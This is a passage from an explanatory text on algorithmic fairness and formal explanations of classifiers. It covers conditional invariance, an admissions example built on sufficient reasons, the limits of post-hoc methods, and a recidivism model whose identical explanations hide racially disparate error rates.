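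For formal explanations, conditional invariance is equivalent to fairness through unawareness if we take the complete reason as the explanation, treat all unprotected features as relevant, and assume that every combination of features can occur. If a classifier satisfies fairness through unawareness, people with the same unprotected features have the same complete reason. If it doesn't, at least two people with the same unprotected features get different decisions, so their complete reasons differ.

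Lisa's case shows what the condition adds when decisions are equal. The college would also admit a woman from an ordinary town with the same grades and exam result, so an auditor who compared only decisions would find no difference. But the only sufficient reason for admitting that woman would be {G, E}, while {G, R} is also a sufficient reason for admitting Lisa.

Popoola and Sheppard also claim that post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, are structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness. Their argument covers methods that observe a model only from the outside, so it doesn't rule out a solver's proof about a model whose full description is available. They warn that fair explanations don't make a model fair. The model that counts prior arrests illustrates this, because it gives Black and white defendants with the same record identical explanations, yet wrongly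 flags Black defendants almost three times as often.
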